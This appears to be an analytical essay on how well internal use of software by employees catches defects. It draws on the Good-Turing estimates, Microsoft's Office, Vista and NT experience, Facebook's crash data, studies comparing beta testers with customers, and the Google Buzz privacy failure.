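*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) proposes using this figure to decide when software is ready for release. The paper assumes an endless supply of defects so rare that no two users ever meet the same one, and treats every defect reported only once as one of these. On this assumption, s/m is the most likely value for the share of failures caused by defects nobody has seen. Some defects reported once are more common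 ones that happened to come up only once, so the figure tends to be too high, which is safer for a release decision than being too low.

s/m tends to overestimate the unseen share because a defect counts towards s if it appears in one report and is absent from the other m − 1, but counts as unseen only if it is absent from all m. Absence from all m reports is slightly less likely than absence from m − 1. If p is now a defect's share of all failures, the average value of s/m is the sum of p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ over all defects, and the average unseen share is the sum of p(1 − p)ᵐ, which cannot be larger.

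The number is exactly the Good–Turing estimate, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge. Their contribution is to apply it to users. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) had already applied it to fuzzing, in which a machine runs a program on many generated inputs. In fuzzing, it estimates the chance that the next input will reach something new, and that chance depends on how the machine generates inputs. When the reports come from people, a defect on the sign-in screen counts for more than one in an obscure menu because more people encounter it.

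The figure is an upper bound only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value in 53 per cent of samples of 25 reports and 89 per cent of samples of 100 reports. If no defect has exactly one report, the estimate is zero, however small the sample. A manager who wants an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence has to add a margin, such as the one McAllester and Schapire derived in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*.

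The method also needs a random sample of what customers will encounter. It doesn't require a written usage profile, but only because it assumes that testers already use the software as customers do, and employees may not. An ordinary bug tracker also distorts the counts, because people file most defects once, however many users encounter them, so common defects look like one-off discoveries. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore recommend telemetry that counts every encounter. They tested their method only on invented populations.

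In those populations, every user meets exactly one defect. Real users may meet none or several, so s/m estimates the chance that the next failure reveals a new defect, which may differ from the chance that the next user meets one. If the 200 reports in the example came from a trial of 9,000 employees, dividing the eight one-off defects by 9,000 gives a better estimate for the next user, about 1 in 1,100 rather than 4 per cent. If each user met ten defects, the chance would be well above 4 per cent.

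Repairs can also make the estimate obsolete. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops everyone who tries the program, and all 200 reports concern it. The estimate is zero, which is correct for that build because nobody can get far enough to meet anything else. Once the company fixes the crash, users reach the rest of the program for the first time, and the old reports can't be used to predict what they will find there. The estimate applies only to the version people were using when they filed the reports, so the company has to start counting again after a repair like this.

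Microsoft's published figures from the Office 2010 trial show what s/m might look like in practice. Crash reports that were the only one of their kind made up 4.4 per cent of the total for Excel and 10 per cent for Outlook. If those reports were sorted correctly, one in ten of Outlook's next crashes would have come from a defect that nobody had seen. Glerum and colleagues assumed that the sorting software had misplaced them, because in their long experience with large samples, real bugs always showed up more than once. That assumption is reasonable with a billion computers, but less so with 9,000 people. A defect that hits 1 user in 9,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of hitting exactly one of them, so some of the lone reports were probably genuine.

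### Why it pays to find the frequent defects first

Some defects occur far more often than others. If all were equally common, dogfooding would be a poor method, because staff would meet either nearly all of them or hardly any. Route Fifty's *Microsoft's Ballmer says 1 percent of software bugs cause 50 percent of errors* (2002) reported Microsoft's finding that 20 per cent of bugs caused 80 per cent of the errors in its products, and 1 per cent caused half. Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get before Windows will fix it?* (2010) repeated the 1 per cent figure for crashes, possibly from the same analysis.

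The figures from the Office trial are at least as lopsided. Microsoft's software sorted the reports into groups, each meant to represent one bug. For the four main Office programs, between 0.06 and 0.23 per cent of the groups accounted for a quarter of the reports. Another quarter was spread over 88 to 93 per cent of the groups.

These counts may understate the concentration, because one bug can produce several groups. Chen's *Work Harder, Not Smarter* describes a programmer who had agreed to halve the crashes and freezes in one component of a product. Five kinds of failure made up more than 60 per cent of the reports, and all five had the same cause. A single fix met the target within two weeks. The team that set the target had expected the work to take two months.

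Staff tend to meet the most common defects first, and those are the ones most worth fixing. Suppose a program has 100 defects. One hits 1 user in 1,000, and the other 99 each hit 1 user in 99,000, so together they cause as many failures as the common one. The 9,000 employees are almost certain to meet the common defect and have about a 9 per cent chance of meeting each rare one, so on average they find fewer than ten defects. Fixing those would remove about 54 per cent of the failures, reducing the total among the company's 100 million customers from 200,000 to about 91,000.

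With frequencies this uneven, putting an average p into the detection formula gives badly wrong answers. The average frequency in this example is 1 user in 50,000, which gives a detection chance of about 0.16, or 16 defects out of 100. But the staff find fewer than ten, because the one common defect raises the average without making the others easier to find. Nielsen and Landauer got good results from an average in their usability studies, but in those studies a single participant or evaluator found about a third of the known problems.

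Microsoft fixes bugs roughly in order of how many reports they attract, and compares each report to a vote. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of crashes, but it doesn't account for how much damage each one does. A bug that wipes the disk of 1 user in a million is very unlikely to affect staff, but it may deserve attention before one that closes a window for 1 user in 1,000.

The gains also shrink as programmers fix the common defects. The 500 largest groups of crashes accounted for 65 per cent of reports from Windows Vista, but 58 per cent from its first major update, after programmers had fixed many of the worst crashes. In the example of 100 defects, a second trial with the same 9,000 employees would find about eight of the 90 or so remaining defects, and fixing them would remove only about 9 per cent of the failures that are left.

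## Defects that internal use has reliably caught

When a few defects cause most of a product's failures, a few thousand employees should find them within weeks, as they did in Microsoft's trial of Office 2010 with 9,000 employees. In each of the four main programs, the 20 most common bugs produced 30 to 50 per cent of the error reports. After three weeks, according to Glerum and colleagues, programmers had fixed bugs responsible for more than 22 per cent of the reports. They collected reports and fixed bugs for another three weeks before releasing a preview to customers.

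This is the best-measured case of dogfooding, and the credit clearly belongs to the staff, since no outsiders took part. But the 22 per cent is a share of the reports employees had already sent, not a measured fall in crashes. We can't tell from it how often the repaired version crashed, or how many of the same bugs customers would have found in their own preview a few weeks later. For those bugs, the benefit of the trial was that the crashes happened to employees instead of customers.

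### Turning crashes into a list of bugs

The programmers could work this quickly because they did not have to read the reports one at a time. A single employee sees too few crashes to know which ones are common. In a 30-day Microsoft study of a pre-release version of MSN Explorer, a web browser, Glerum and colleagues found that less than 1 per cent of users had any failure, and less than a quarter of those had a second. At that rate, fewer than 90 of 9,000 employees would have a failure in a month, and most of them would have only one. Each might assume it was a one-off, even if half of them had hit the same bug.

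Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft introduced in 1999, groups these isolated failures. When a program crashes, the computer creates a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the position of the failing instruction. Another computer that crashes at the same point produces the same label, so Microsoft's server can count the two together. For more than 90 per cent of reports, the server already has enough information about the failure and only adds one to the count. Otherwise, it requests a small extract from the program's memory.

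Different bugs can get the same label. Suppose Word has one bug in drawing tables and another in printing, and both pass a bad address to a routine that copies memory. Both crashes happen inside the copying routine, so they get the same label. The extract from memory helps to separate them because it records which routine had called which when the program failed. The server scores each routine from 0 to 5 by how likely it is to have caused the crash, and attributes the crash to the routine with the highest score. The copying routine scores 0 because it only uses the addresses that other code gives it. The server therefore attributes one crash to the table code and the other to the printing code.

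In the Office trial, the more common mistake was to split one bug into several groups, so that two programmers may investigate the same bug separately. Reports outside their bug's main group made up 8 per cent of the total for Outlook and 31 per cent for PowerPoint. The system can still work despite many such mistakes, because a bug that programmers overlook keeps generating reports.

Grouping crash reports can greatly reduce the work of handling them. In Microsoft's *More about the impact of clicking Send Error Report*, a developer tallied 291,280 crash reports for Visual Studio Team Foundation, a product for teams of programmers, and found that they came down to 234 entries in the bug database. The team had fixed 152 of these, and another 36 were duplicates. These 188 entries covered 99 per cent of the reports. The team could not reproduce 18 others, which had generated only 819 reports.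 Because the reports came from a beta programme, they do not show that employees would have found the same bugs.

Common crashes can also be easy to fix once programmers know about them. According to Microsoft's *Please send in crash reports*, the Visual Studio team collected crash reports from staff using interim builds before it considered a beta. When the team started using automatic reports, nearly every crash took about a minute to fix, typically by adding a check for a missing value. Such crashes then made up a smaller share of the total. The account doesn't separate employees' crashes from customers', but it suggests why three weeks was long enough for the Office programmers to make a difference.

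The figure for Windows Vista is larger. Microsoft's programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that Windows Error Reporting had found in beta releases. But Microsoft collected pre-release reports from both employees and outside beta testers, so the total does not show how many of the bugs were found through dogfooding.

The Vista programmers had already fixed more than 100,000 bugs using tools that analyse code for mistakes, so the 5,000 bugs found through real use are good evidence that it exposes faults such tools miss. The 20-to-1 ratio overstates how useful the tools were, because they can flag mistakes that no user would ever trigger, whereas each of the 5,000 bugs had caused a failure on somebody's computer.

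### Windows NT's developers on their own system

The developers of Windows NT began using their product at a much rougher stage than Office's users did. They started writing code in February 1989 and shipped the first version in July 1993. Dave Cutler, who led the project, ordered his programmers to run NT themselves once it was usable, according to jmmv.dev's *Windows NT peeking into the cradle* (2023), an engineer's review of the reissued project history *Showstopper!* (Zachary, 2026). Cutler wanted them to live with each other's mistakes so that they would have a strong reason to fix them and to make fewer.

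In March 1991 the laboratory that compiled NT moved onto NT as well, so Microsoft was using NT to build NT. Thurrott's *Programming Windows* describes how internal use expanded during that year. The developers replaced a version that accepted only typed commands with one that had graphics. They then switched their network from the old LAN Manager software to NT's own networking, which first appeared in a build in mid-August. From then on, NT servers held the team's shared files, and every server crash disrupted the whole team, so nobody had to file a report to get it noticed.

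Planned testing, rather than daily use, caught the crudest faults, such as code that would not compile and builds that would not start. *Windows A Software Engineering Odyssey*, a set of slides by Lucovsky, an engineer on the project, describes how the build lab gathered the latest code each morning and compiled it, which took five hours. One or two errors usually interrupted the process, and staff fixed them by hand. The lab then checked that the build would start, tested it briefly, and at 4 p.m. began running it under heavy load on about 100 machines. Dogfooding was more useful for faults that got past these tests, such as a server that passed a brief test but crashed while people were working.

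The routine became harder to sustain as the team grew. Lucovsky estimated that each of the 200 developers on the first version broke the shared code about twice a year, or roughly one fault a day across the team, and that each fault took 20 minutes to fix. By Windows 2000, there were 1,400 developers, and he estimated four faults a year each and 40 minutes per repair, or more than ten hours of repairs every day. These are rules of thumb, but they fit another developer's recollection in Microsoft's *It's on the whiteboard* that a system designed for about 20 people broke down when hundreds used it, and that the team often went for days without a good build. Making offenders wear goat horns did not help. Eventually Cutler moved into the build lab, and anyone who broke the build had to explain the mistake to him in person.

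A company can't dogfood a product on days when it has no working build. The Windows group later gave each team its own copy of the code, so that a mistake disrupted only the team that made it until that team had tested its changes and passed them on. Fewer people encountered each new defect as a result, but employees had a usable product to work with.

The NT team ran NT every day but did not notice everything it lacked. When the code was about 80 per cent complete, Paul Maritz asked whether he could store a spreadsheet that only Bill Gates could open. He could not, and adding the necessary security took several more months. The programmers spent their days sharing code, so they probably had little reason to try locking each other out. Early on, Windows Error Reporting also helped programmers find rare bugs in NT and Office that were more than five years old. Years of use inside and outside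 Microsoft had not been enough to isolate them.

The accounts of NT are convincing evidence that dogfooding exposed disruptive failures early. None of them includes a count of the bugs that developers found this way, so we can't use them to compare dogfooding with the stress tests.

### Facebook's crash rates

Rossi and colleagues concluded from Facebook's published data that dogfooding and outside testing were critical to the quality of its phone apps. The alpha version of the Android app crashed roughly ten times as often as the public version. Crash rates sometimes spiked in the beta, but not in the public version. From 2012, each public release had at most one critical issue, even as developers made many more changes.

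These figures show that Facebook removed many defects before release, but not that employees found them. The Android alpha and beta users were outsiders. Facebook also ran automated tests every few hours and had a contract team of about 100 people testing the apps by hand. Alpha volunteers may have had different phones and habits from the public, which could account for part of the tenfold difference. Rossi and colleagues attributed the low number of critical issues to testing and to the meetings Facebook held after each such issue to work out how to prevent a repeat.

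The iPhone and Android apps allow a rough comparison, because employees preferred iPhones, so internal use covered that app much better. After release, the iPhone app had about 2.6 medium-priority issues per 10,000 developer changes, and the Android app had 3. For low-priority issues, the figures were about 10 and 12. Rossi and colleagues suggested that one reason for the Android app's extra faults was the far greater variety of hardware it runs on. Its 3 million beta testers, on the other hand, presumably helped to keep the number down. The comparison can't separate these effects from that of dogfooding.

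Facebook also shortened the time between Android releases from four weeks to two and then to one, with no apparent effect on the crash rate. Employees may not need long with each version if it contains fewer changes. Better automated testing could equally have made up for the lost time, since Facebook was building new testing tools during the same period.

Facebook did not compare versions that had an internal trial with versions released without one, so it could not measure what employees contributed. A company with a billion users would understandably be reluctant to skip the trial for some releases.

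### What practitioners say they find

Most companies are much smaller than Microsoft or Facebook, and their developers often use the product without a formal programme. For *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024), Tkalich, Klotins and colleagues interviewed 19 people about 13 products from companies with offices in Norway. The developers of seven of these products acted as users. The seven included an online bank, a journey planner, a service for coaching athletes and a calculation tool for construction engineers.

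The interviewees valued this mainly because it was quick and cheap. It helped them check whether a feature worked as intended and imagine how a customer might react, without paying to recruit test participants. The bank's technical lead said that a developer might notice a bug while using the mobile bank and fix it the next day. When the person who finds a defect can also fix it, the repair doesn't depend on a report that someone could lose or ignore.

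Experience of the customer's work helped too. The product manager for the construction tool was an engineer who had worked on similar projects and so had a good idea of what the tool should do. Tkalich and colleagues suggested that using developers as users suits products for the general public, whose needs the developers are more likely to share. In their sample, developers acted as users for four of the six general products and three of the seven specialist ones. That fits the suggestion, but the difference would almost have disappeared if developers had been users of three of the general products instead of four.

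Teams behind six products also tried features on friends, relatives or colleagues. A developer on the journey planner showed new functions to their 14-year-old daughter to gauge whether they were understandable. This can quickly reveal an obvious error, but it isn't dogfooding, because the daughter did not depend on the app to get around.

Developers did not catch every defect by using their own software. One team used its own program for tracking ships' emissions, but pilot customers still called to say that some things in it looked very strange.

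The interviews are reasonable evidence that developers find simple functional bugs and awkward features by using their own products, but weak evidence of how many they find. Tkalich and colleagues asked people how they gathered feedback in general, and did not count defects or compare teams that used their own products with teams that did not. The interviewees were also judging a method they had chosen partly because it saved money. Tkalich and colleagues doubted that what developers learn from their own use would apply to a wider public.

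### Kinds of defect

Frequent crashes are the only kind of defect with good counts based on employees' use alone. For other kinds, the case that internal use catches them rests more on why employees would be likely to run into them.

Internal use is good at catching installation and upgrade faults because employees in an early release ring may install a new version every day, while most customers do so only occasionally. If one installation in 10,000 fails, and 1,000 employees install each daily build, somebody will have a failure about once every ten working days. Windows Error Reporting records failed installations as well as crashes, so the company would learn of many of them automatically. However, employees usually upgrade from the previous day's build, so daily installation doesn't test upgrades from versions that are several years old, which some customers may still be running.

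Employees are also well placed to find clashes between their company's own products, because they often use several unfinished ones together, as Microsoft's Windows division did with Windows and Exchange. Clashes with other companies' products are much harder for them to find. Microsoft once received many crash reports that seemed to point to a fault in Windows, but 96 per cent of the affected computers had the same outside company's device driver, a program that lets Windows control a piece of hardware. The driver's maker found the bug in its own code. Microsoft could see this pattern because it had reports from users everywhere. By 2009 it had encountered more than 2 million device models, and an average of 25 new drivers came out every day, far more than any company could try on its employees' machines.

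Obvious slowness interrupts work, so people notice it even if they don't know its cause. Windows also automatically sends a report when a program does not respond to the user for five seconds, and developers can add timers to particular tasks. Tracing the cause was difficult in Windows XP, which grouped together every freeze in a given version of a program, whatever the cause. Later versions could work out which part of the program was holding up the others. However, Glerum and colleagues did not say how many of these faults employees reported. A program that runs well on a new office computer may also be slow on an old one at home.

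Friction in daily tasks includes confusing menus, needless steps and features that work but are irritating to use. Joel Spolsky's list of problems in CityDesk shows how quickly real use can reveal it. The *Showstopper!* review, whose writer ran development versions of two other operating systems for years, argues that people have little incentive to find and fix such problems in a system unless they use it regularly. However, employees who use a product for a long time may stop noticing these problems and learn to work around them.

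| Kind of defect | Why employees run into it | Strength of the evidence that internal use catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent crashes | Many people do the same common tasks, and automatic reports reveal which crashes they share | Strong: the Office 2010 trial counted reports from employees alone |
| Installation and upgrade faults | Employees install new builds far more often than customers do | Limited: Windows records failed installations, but Glerum and colleagues give no separate count for employees |
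| Clashes between components | Employees run several of the company's unfinished products together | Moderate for the company's own products, where developers describe such failures; weak for other companies' hardware and software |
| Obvious slowness | Delays interrupt work that employees have to finish | Limited: automatic reports detect freezes and slow tasks, but there are no figures for employees alone |
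| Friction in daily tasks | Employees repeat the same tasks and can't easily avoid an awkward feature | Moderate: Spolsky's list and the interviews by Tkalich and colleagues agree, but neither compares employees with customers |

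## Defects missed because employees are not typical users

Even if 9,000 employees use a build, they cannot find a defect that none of them is in a position to trigger. Most employees are of working age, know what the product should do, and use equipment that their employer chose. Customers are more varied, but companies have published very little about how much their staff differ from customers. The best measurements compare customers with outside volunteers who try beta versions, so the results apply only indirectly to employees.

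### What Microsoft and ESET measured

Microsoft's programmers made thousands of reliability improvements during the beta releases of Windows Vista, which went on general sale in early 2007. Yet programs seemed to crash and freeze more often with each new version. *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2011) traced this to a change in how people were using Windows. The researchers had data from users who had agreed to share how long their computers ran, which programs they opened, and any failures. They compared the first 15 days after installation for the beta and the released version.

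| Use in the first 15 days | Second beta, installed June 2006 | Released version, installed February 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran no popular programs other than those supplied with Windows | 18% of computers | 24% of computers |
| Ran 1 to 3 such programs | 45% | 6% |
| Ran 10 or more | 6% | 44% |
| Was switched on for less than one day in total | 30% | 8% |

Many beta testers hardly used the system, and others seem to have left it idle or run automated tests on it. The 24 per cent of released computers that ran no other programs were probably demonstration machines, since this group disappeared within a few months. A computer that runs two programs for an hour a day has few chances to fail, so when busier users arrived, failures per computer rose even though Windows had fewer defects.

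To correct for this, Xue and colleagues sorted the computers into ten groups by running time and number of programs. They counted computers from groups that were scarce among beta testers several times over, until the mix of beta testers matched the mix of customers. Based on the table, a beta computer that ran ten or more programs would have to count about seven times as much as before. After the correction, Vista no longer appeared to get worse. When they used a near-final version to predict the released version's crash and freeze rates, the error fell from 48.5 to 21.9 per cent for crashes and from 50.6 to 12.6 per cent for freezes.

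In *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software*, Li, Kivett and colleagues (2011) examined 18 characteristics of use among millions of Windows users. The five most important were the number of programs a computer ran, whether its manufacturer had installed Windows, whether Windows was the 64-bit version, and whether the user belonged to either of two groups defined by language or region. All five differed between beta testers and customers, and adjusting for the differences made predictions of quality about 59 per cent more accurate. The difference in who installed Windows makes sense, because hardly anyone buys a computer with a beta already on it. A fault that depends on how a manufacturer sets up Windows could therefore easily stay hidden until release.

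Beta testers sometimes behave much like customers. Xue and colleagues found that people used the near-final version of Vista's first major update much as they later used the released one. The uncorrected prediction of the crash rate was off by only 3.1 per cent.

The correction did not work for Microsoft's own employees. Xue and colleagues gave no figures, but they believed it failed because staff had standard hardware and software. Everyone in the Windows organization, for example, had the same antivirus product. An antivirus program inspects files as other programs open them, so each brand can clash with Windows in its own way, and a trial among people with one brand will not reveal a clash with another. Counting some employees several times doesn't help if no employee has the other brand. Xue and colleagues made this point only briefly, in a paper about beta testers, but their system collected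 data on both groups.

*A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users*, conducted at the security software company ESET, is more reassuring about outside testers. It started with 87,896 installations by beta testers in 2015 and 536,275 by regular users in early 2016. Anyone could download the beta. The researchers removed duplicates and ESET's own staff, then measured differences between the groups on a scale where 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The differences in processor speed, memory and Windows version all scored below 0.06. The beta testers had almost every combination of processor class, memory and Windows version found among regular users, and the missing combinations accounted for only 52 regular installations.

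The difference by continent was much larger, at 0.26. Beta testers were more often in South America and Europe, and regular users in Asia, Africa and Australia. The study covered only the English version of the software, which may have exaggerated the gap, since it would not have counted South Americans who bought the product in their own language as regular users.

The researchers concluded that the beta testers represented regular users reasonably well. That seems fair for the characteristics they measured, but they did not compare failures, so we can't tell whether the difference in countries between the two groups hid any defects. ESET could also recruit its volunteers from more than 100 million users. An employer can't count on the same variety among its staff, and the study excluded employees, so it doesn't measure how much less varied they are.

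### Equipment, settings and files

Employees can find device-specific defects only on the devices they have. Rossi and colleagues noted that Facebook's staff preferred iPhones, so a defect that appeared only with one manufacturer's camera or one version of Android could easily get through an internal trial, however thoroughly employees tested the iPhone app.

Good equipment also hides slowness. A new phone with plenty of memory can keep an app loaded in the background, so an engineer may rarely wait for it to start, while the owner of an old phone waits every time. Kudrjavets, Thomas and Nagappan (2022), in *The Evolving Landscape of Software Performance Engineering*, write that engineers are a biased sample for finding slowdowns because they have better hardware, use the product differently and choose unusual settings. They found dogfooding valuable for catching obvious slowness early, but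 a poor guide to what an average user experiences. They drew on five years' work on a database engine and a collection of phone apps at a large online company, including annual discussions among its performance engineers. They did not run a formal survey or measure the bias, but they had good opportunities to observe it.

Some employees do not use the same program as customers. Engineers often run debug builds, which contain extra checks and log the program's activity in detail. These slow the program down, so an engineer who notices a delay may reasonably blame the build and not report it. They can also change the order of events and so hide a defect that depends on timing. Staff may also use a build with features that customers lack, such as Anthropic's internal build of Claude Code, its programming tool.

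Switches for individual features make the differences harder to track. Ten on/off switches allow 1,024 combinations, and Kudrjavets and colleagues wrote that a product may have hundreds of switches. No company can test every combination, but it can at least make sure that some employees use the one most customers will get, which often has the experimental features turned off.

Customers also use software on their own files. In *Field Testing of Software Applications*, Gazzola (2017) studied why testing had missed defects in three groups of open-source software: the OpenOffice programs, the document system Nuxeo, and add-ons for Eclipse, a programming tool. Of more than 400 bug reports, 119 contained enough information to use. Gazzola blamed weak testing for about 30 per cent of the defects and judged that the other 70 per cent would have been very hard or impossible to find in-house.

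Only two of the 119 failures were strictly impossible to test for. The most common difficulty was the number of possible cases. For example, a word processor might display text wrongly only for certain characters in one font at one size. More than half of the failures depended on something like a particular file, and about a fifth depended on the operating system.

The 70 per cent figure is about planned testing, and employees might not have missed the same defects. An employee who writes real documents all day will try combinations of fonts and characters that no tester would list, but only in the kinds of documents that a software company produces. The developers of a spreadsheet program may never open anything like a hospital's 15-year-old staff rota, so they could miss a defect that appears only in such files. The estimate also depends on Gazzola's judgement of what a good tester could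 have found, and on reports from only three projects.

### Language and country

Employees who all work in English will miss faults in other languages. In the email program from earlier sections, a button just wide enough for "Forward" may cut off the German "Weiterleiten". An Arabic reader needs the layout reversed. Misread dates can do more harm. The date 03/04 means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain, so a reminder feature that assumes the American order could work for months in an American office while sending British customers their reminders on the wrong day.

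The Windows and ESET data both suggest that these differences matter. Two of the five characteristics that Li and colleagues found most important were defined by language or region, and ESET's testers differed most from its customers by country. Neither result shows which defects were responsible. Language can also correlate with other factors, such as which programs are popular in a country and how old its computers are.

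Offices abroad help less if everyone in them uses the English version to work with headquarters. After translators had added new text to Facebook's apps, the company used contract testers rather than its own staff to check how the screens looked. Those checks should catch a label that doesn't fit its button. They are less likely to catch a translation that is correct yet confusing to someone trying to use the feature, which real use in that language would expose.

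### Skill, age and disability

An employee who can't find a feature can ask the person who built it. Employees also know the company's own names for things and which warnings are harmless. They are therefore likely to miss unclear instructions, unhelpful error messages and confusing first steps, such as the password request that misled the AOL customers in Joel Spolsky's anecdote.

Even outside volunteers who test software tend to know more about computers than the average customer. ESET's beta testers rated their computer skills at 4.46 out of 6, against 4.18 for regular users, and were more often IT technicians. They were also more than twice as likely to open the screen for changing the installation folder, although only 2.6 per cent of them did so. These differences are small. Employees of a software company probably know more still, but the study did not measure this.

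Experts may also disagree with customers about whether something is a defect. *How do software practitioners perceive human-centric defects?* (Chauhan, Arora and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user of OpenEMR, a medical records program, who complained that its training videos were out of date and did not explain some important settings. An experienced user might not think anything was wrong, and developers testing OpenEMR on themselves would not have needed the videos.

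Chauhan and colleagues call this a human-centric defect, one that arises from differences among users such as age, language, culture, gender or disability. They also cite the taxi app Uber, where they found the option to request a child seat confusing and not available everywhere. Passengers without small children would never notice, but a parent may be unable to book a usable car. A colour-blind parent may also have trouble with the design of the screen.

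Dogfooding misses more of these defects for some groups of users than for others. A large software company will have plenty of parents and some colour-blind employees, and it could find such defects if those people used the relevant features and reported what went wrong. It may have very few blind employees who use a screen reader, which reads the contents of the display aloud. It will have no employees who are children and hardly any over 75. Even ESET's far larger group of beta testers had gaps in the ages it covered. The regular users who answered a questionnaire included 113 women in their seventies who had either a college education or only primary schooling, but no beta tester matched either description.

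Awareness of differences among users is also low. Chauhan and colleagues surveyed 50 people who develop software or report defects, interviewed ten, and found that teams often overlooked these differences or gave them too little weight. The sample is small, and the study provides evidence about attitudes but doesn't show how many defects of this kind reach customers.

### Google Buzz

Google Buzz, a social network that Google added to Gmail on 9 February 2010, is a clear case of a product failing in public after a large internal trial. Ho (2010), in *Google Buzz in Gmail*, told users there was "nothing to set up", because they automatically followed the people they emailed and chatted with most. More than 20,000 Google employees had been able to test Buzz before its launch. Within 24 hours of the launch, several users discovered that their Google profile pages showed whom they followed and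 who followed them (Boulton, 2010, *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says*). Since Buzz had picked those people from users' email and chats, the lists could reveal private relationships.

Google Buzz's contact sharing was dangerous for some people. Consumerist's *Google Buzz Contact Sharing Not Just Potentially Embarrassing* (2010) quotes a blogger, Harriet Jacobs, who used her private Gmail account mainly to write to her boyfriend and her mother. Her third most frequent contact was her abusive ex-husband. She wrote that Buzz had let her frequent contacts see her activity on Google Reader, a service for following websites, including comments she usually shared with her boyfriend. Google received thousands of complaints about the disclosure of users' contacts, who in some cases included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers or competitors.

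Two days after the launch, tens of millions of people had tried Buzz. In *Millions of Buzz users, and improvements based on your feedback* (2010), its product manager, Todd Jackson, acknowledged that some people thought Buzz had made their contacts public without their knowledge. Google made the setting for hiding the lists easier to find, but this did not satisfy users. On 13 February, in *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback* (2010), Jackson apologized and announced that Buzz would suggest people to follow instead of choosing them automatically, and would stop connecting users' Reader items and photo albums by itself. Jackson said that Buzz had connected only material that was already public, but this would probably not have reassured anyone who had depended on a former partner not knowing where to look.

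People who had already joined had to wait longer for the new start-up screen. Google promised to show it to them within a couple of weeks, but did not ask them to confirm their choices until 5 April, nearly eight weeks after the launch (Jackson, 2010, *Confirm your Buzz settings*). The screen could stop further disclosure, but it could not undo the disclosure of names that an ex-husband or an employer had already seen.

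GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010) reports that Jackson thought the number of people uncomfortable with Buzz showed that testing it among employees had not been enough. According to Boulton, he also told the BBC that Google had not put Buzz through its Trusted Tester programme, which gave unreleased products to employees' friends and families. Bradley Horowitz, the vice president who oversaw Buzz, said he had not predicted the outcome.

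A shortage of testers does not explain the miss. If even 1 employee in 1,000 had a dangerous or secret relationship that their email would reveal, Google had about 20 such people. The closed trial may have hidden the danger from them, because only employees could use Buzz. An employee's followers would all have been colleagues, and an ex-husband could not have joined unless he worked at Google too. Anyone who tried Buzz on a work account would have seen a list of people from the office, which would have revealed nothing secret. Somebody may also have objected and the team ignored them. Google's explanations at the time don't establish which happened.

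Lauren Weinstein speculated on a privacy mailing list that internal use had led Google to choices that did not suit users worldwide, but stressed that this was a guess. The researcher danah boyd came to a related view without examining how Google worked internally. According to Gizmodo's *On Google Buzz’s Awkward Launch*, she told a conference that Buzz was technically sound but had non-technical flaws, chiefly its closeness to Gmail, which people thought of as private. If she was right, employees looking for malfunctions would have found little to report, because Buzz was doing what its designers intended.

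In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that some of Buzz's controls did not work as described. At the launch, Gmail users could click "Sweet! Check out Buzz" or "Nah, go to my inbox". The FTC said that Google enrolled some of the people who declined in parts of Buzz anyway, and that a link labelled "Turn Off Buzz" did not remove users completely. If so, anybody could have triggered these defects, whatever their private life. But employees who were testing Buzz had little reason to refuse it, and an internal trial may include nobody who declines the product and then checks what happened.

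The FTC also alleged that Google had broken its privacy promises by using Gmail information for a social network without permission. Google settled, agreeing to set up a comprehensive privacy programme and have outside auditors check it every two years for 20 years. The FTC noted that its complaint was not a finding that Google had broken the law, and that the settlement was not an admission. Google later closed Buzz, according to *In re Google Buzz*, a page by EPIC, the privacy group that had complained to the FTC.

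Buzz could also help people who meant harm. CircleID's *Google Buzzkill* quotes Evgeny Morozov, a writer on authoritarian governments and the internet, who said that if he worked for the Iranian or Chinese government, he would immediately search activists' Buzz accounts for connections he had not known about. Employees who use a product for work do not normally spam their colleagues, impersonate them or map their friendships, so dogfooding is poorly suited to finding defects that only someone hostile would exploit. More employees, or more varied ones, would not help much. A company has to plan tests in which somebody deliberately attacks the product.

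### Finding more typical testers

The most direct remedy is to recruit testers from the groups that the staff lack. As the subgroup calculation showed, a few hundred people from a missing group can be more useful than thousands who resemble the existing testers. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users* advises companies to choose testers more carefully when they have fewer of them. It cites a software company in the 1990s that tested a product at a single customer's site and made several changes to suit that site. The product became so specialized that the company could not sell it to other organizations. Testing with an unrepresentative group can therefore miss defects and also lead developers to make the product worse for everyone else.

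To recruit this way, a company has to know what its customers are like before they have the product. Microsoft solved this for Windows 7 by comparing its testers with people who were using the previous version. It used a full year of data so that a busy or quiet season would not distort the comparison. Any company with telemetry on an existing product could compare its employees with its customers in a similar way to find which customers the employees don't represent. This would reveal only the kinds of difference that the telemetry records, so Google could not have foreseen the problem with Jacobs's ex-husband from data on processors and languages.

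Microsoft considered accepting only beta testers who would use Windows as customers did, but decided against it. People it hadn't chosen could still get the beta from file-sharing sites, and hardware makers needed it to check their devices, even if their use was untypical. It was easier to adjust the failure figures afterwards. Adjustment is the better way to estimate how often customers will have failures, which helps in deciding whether to release. But it doesn't find defects that no tester has met, so recruiting testers who resemble customers is better for finding defects.

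Lending staff ordinary devices is a simpler remedy. Facebook could have given cheap Android phones to employees who preferred iPhones, and a company could require some engineers to use five-year-old laptops. This should reveal slowness and device-specific faults. But an employee who keeps an iPhone for personal calls and opens the lent phone twice a week isn't relying on it, so much of the value of dogfooding is lost. The loan also doesn't change the employee's language, skill or habits.

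The Windows data give another reason not to expect too much from lending employees different machines. Xue and colleagues found that program failure rates on Vista depended more on how people used their computers than on how the computers were configured. An employee who runs the same three programs on an older laptop will still miss the problems of somebody who runs twelve. The finding covers crashes and freezes in programs. Crashes of the whole operating system often come from hardware or its drivers, so they may depend more on the device, and a varied set of machines should help more in catching them.

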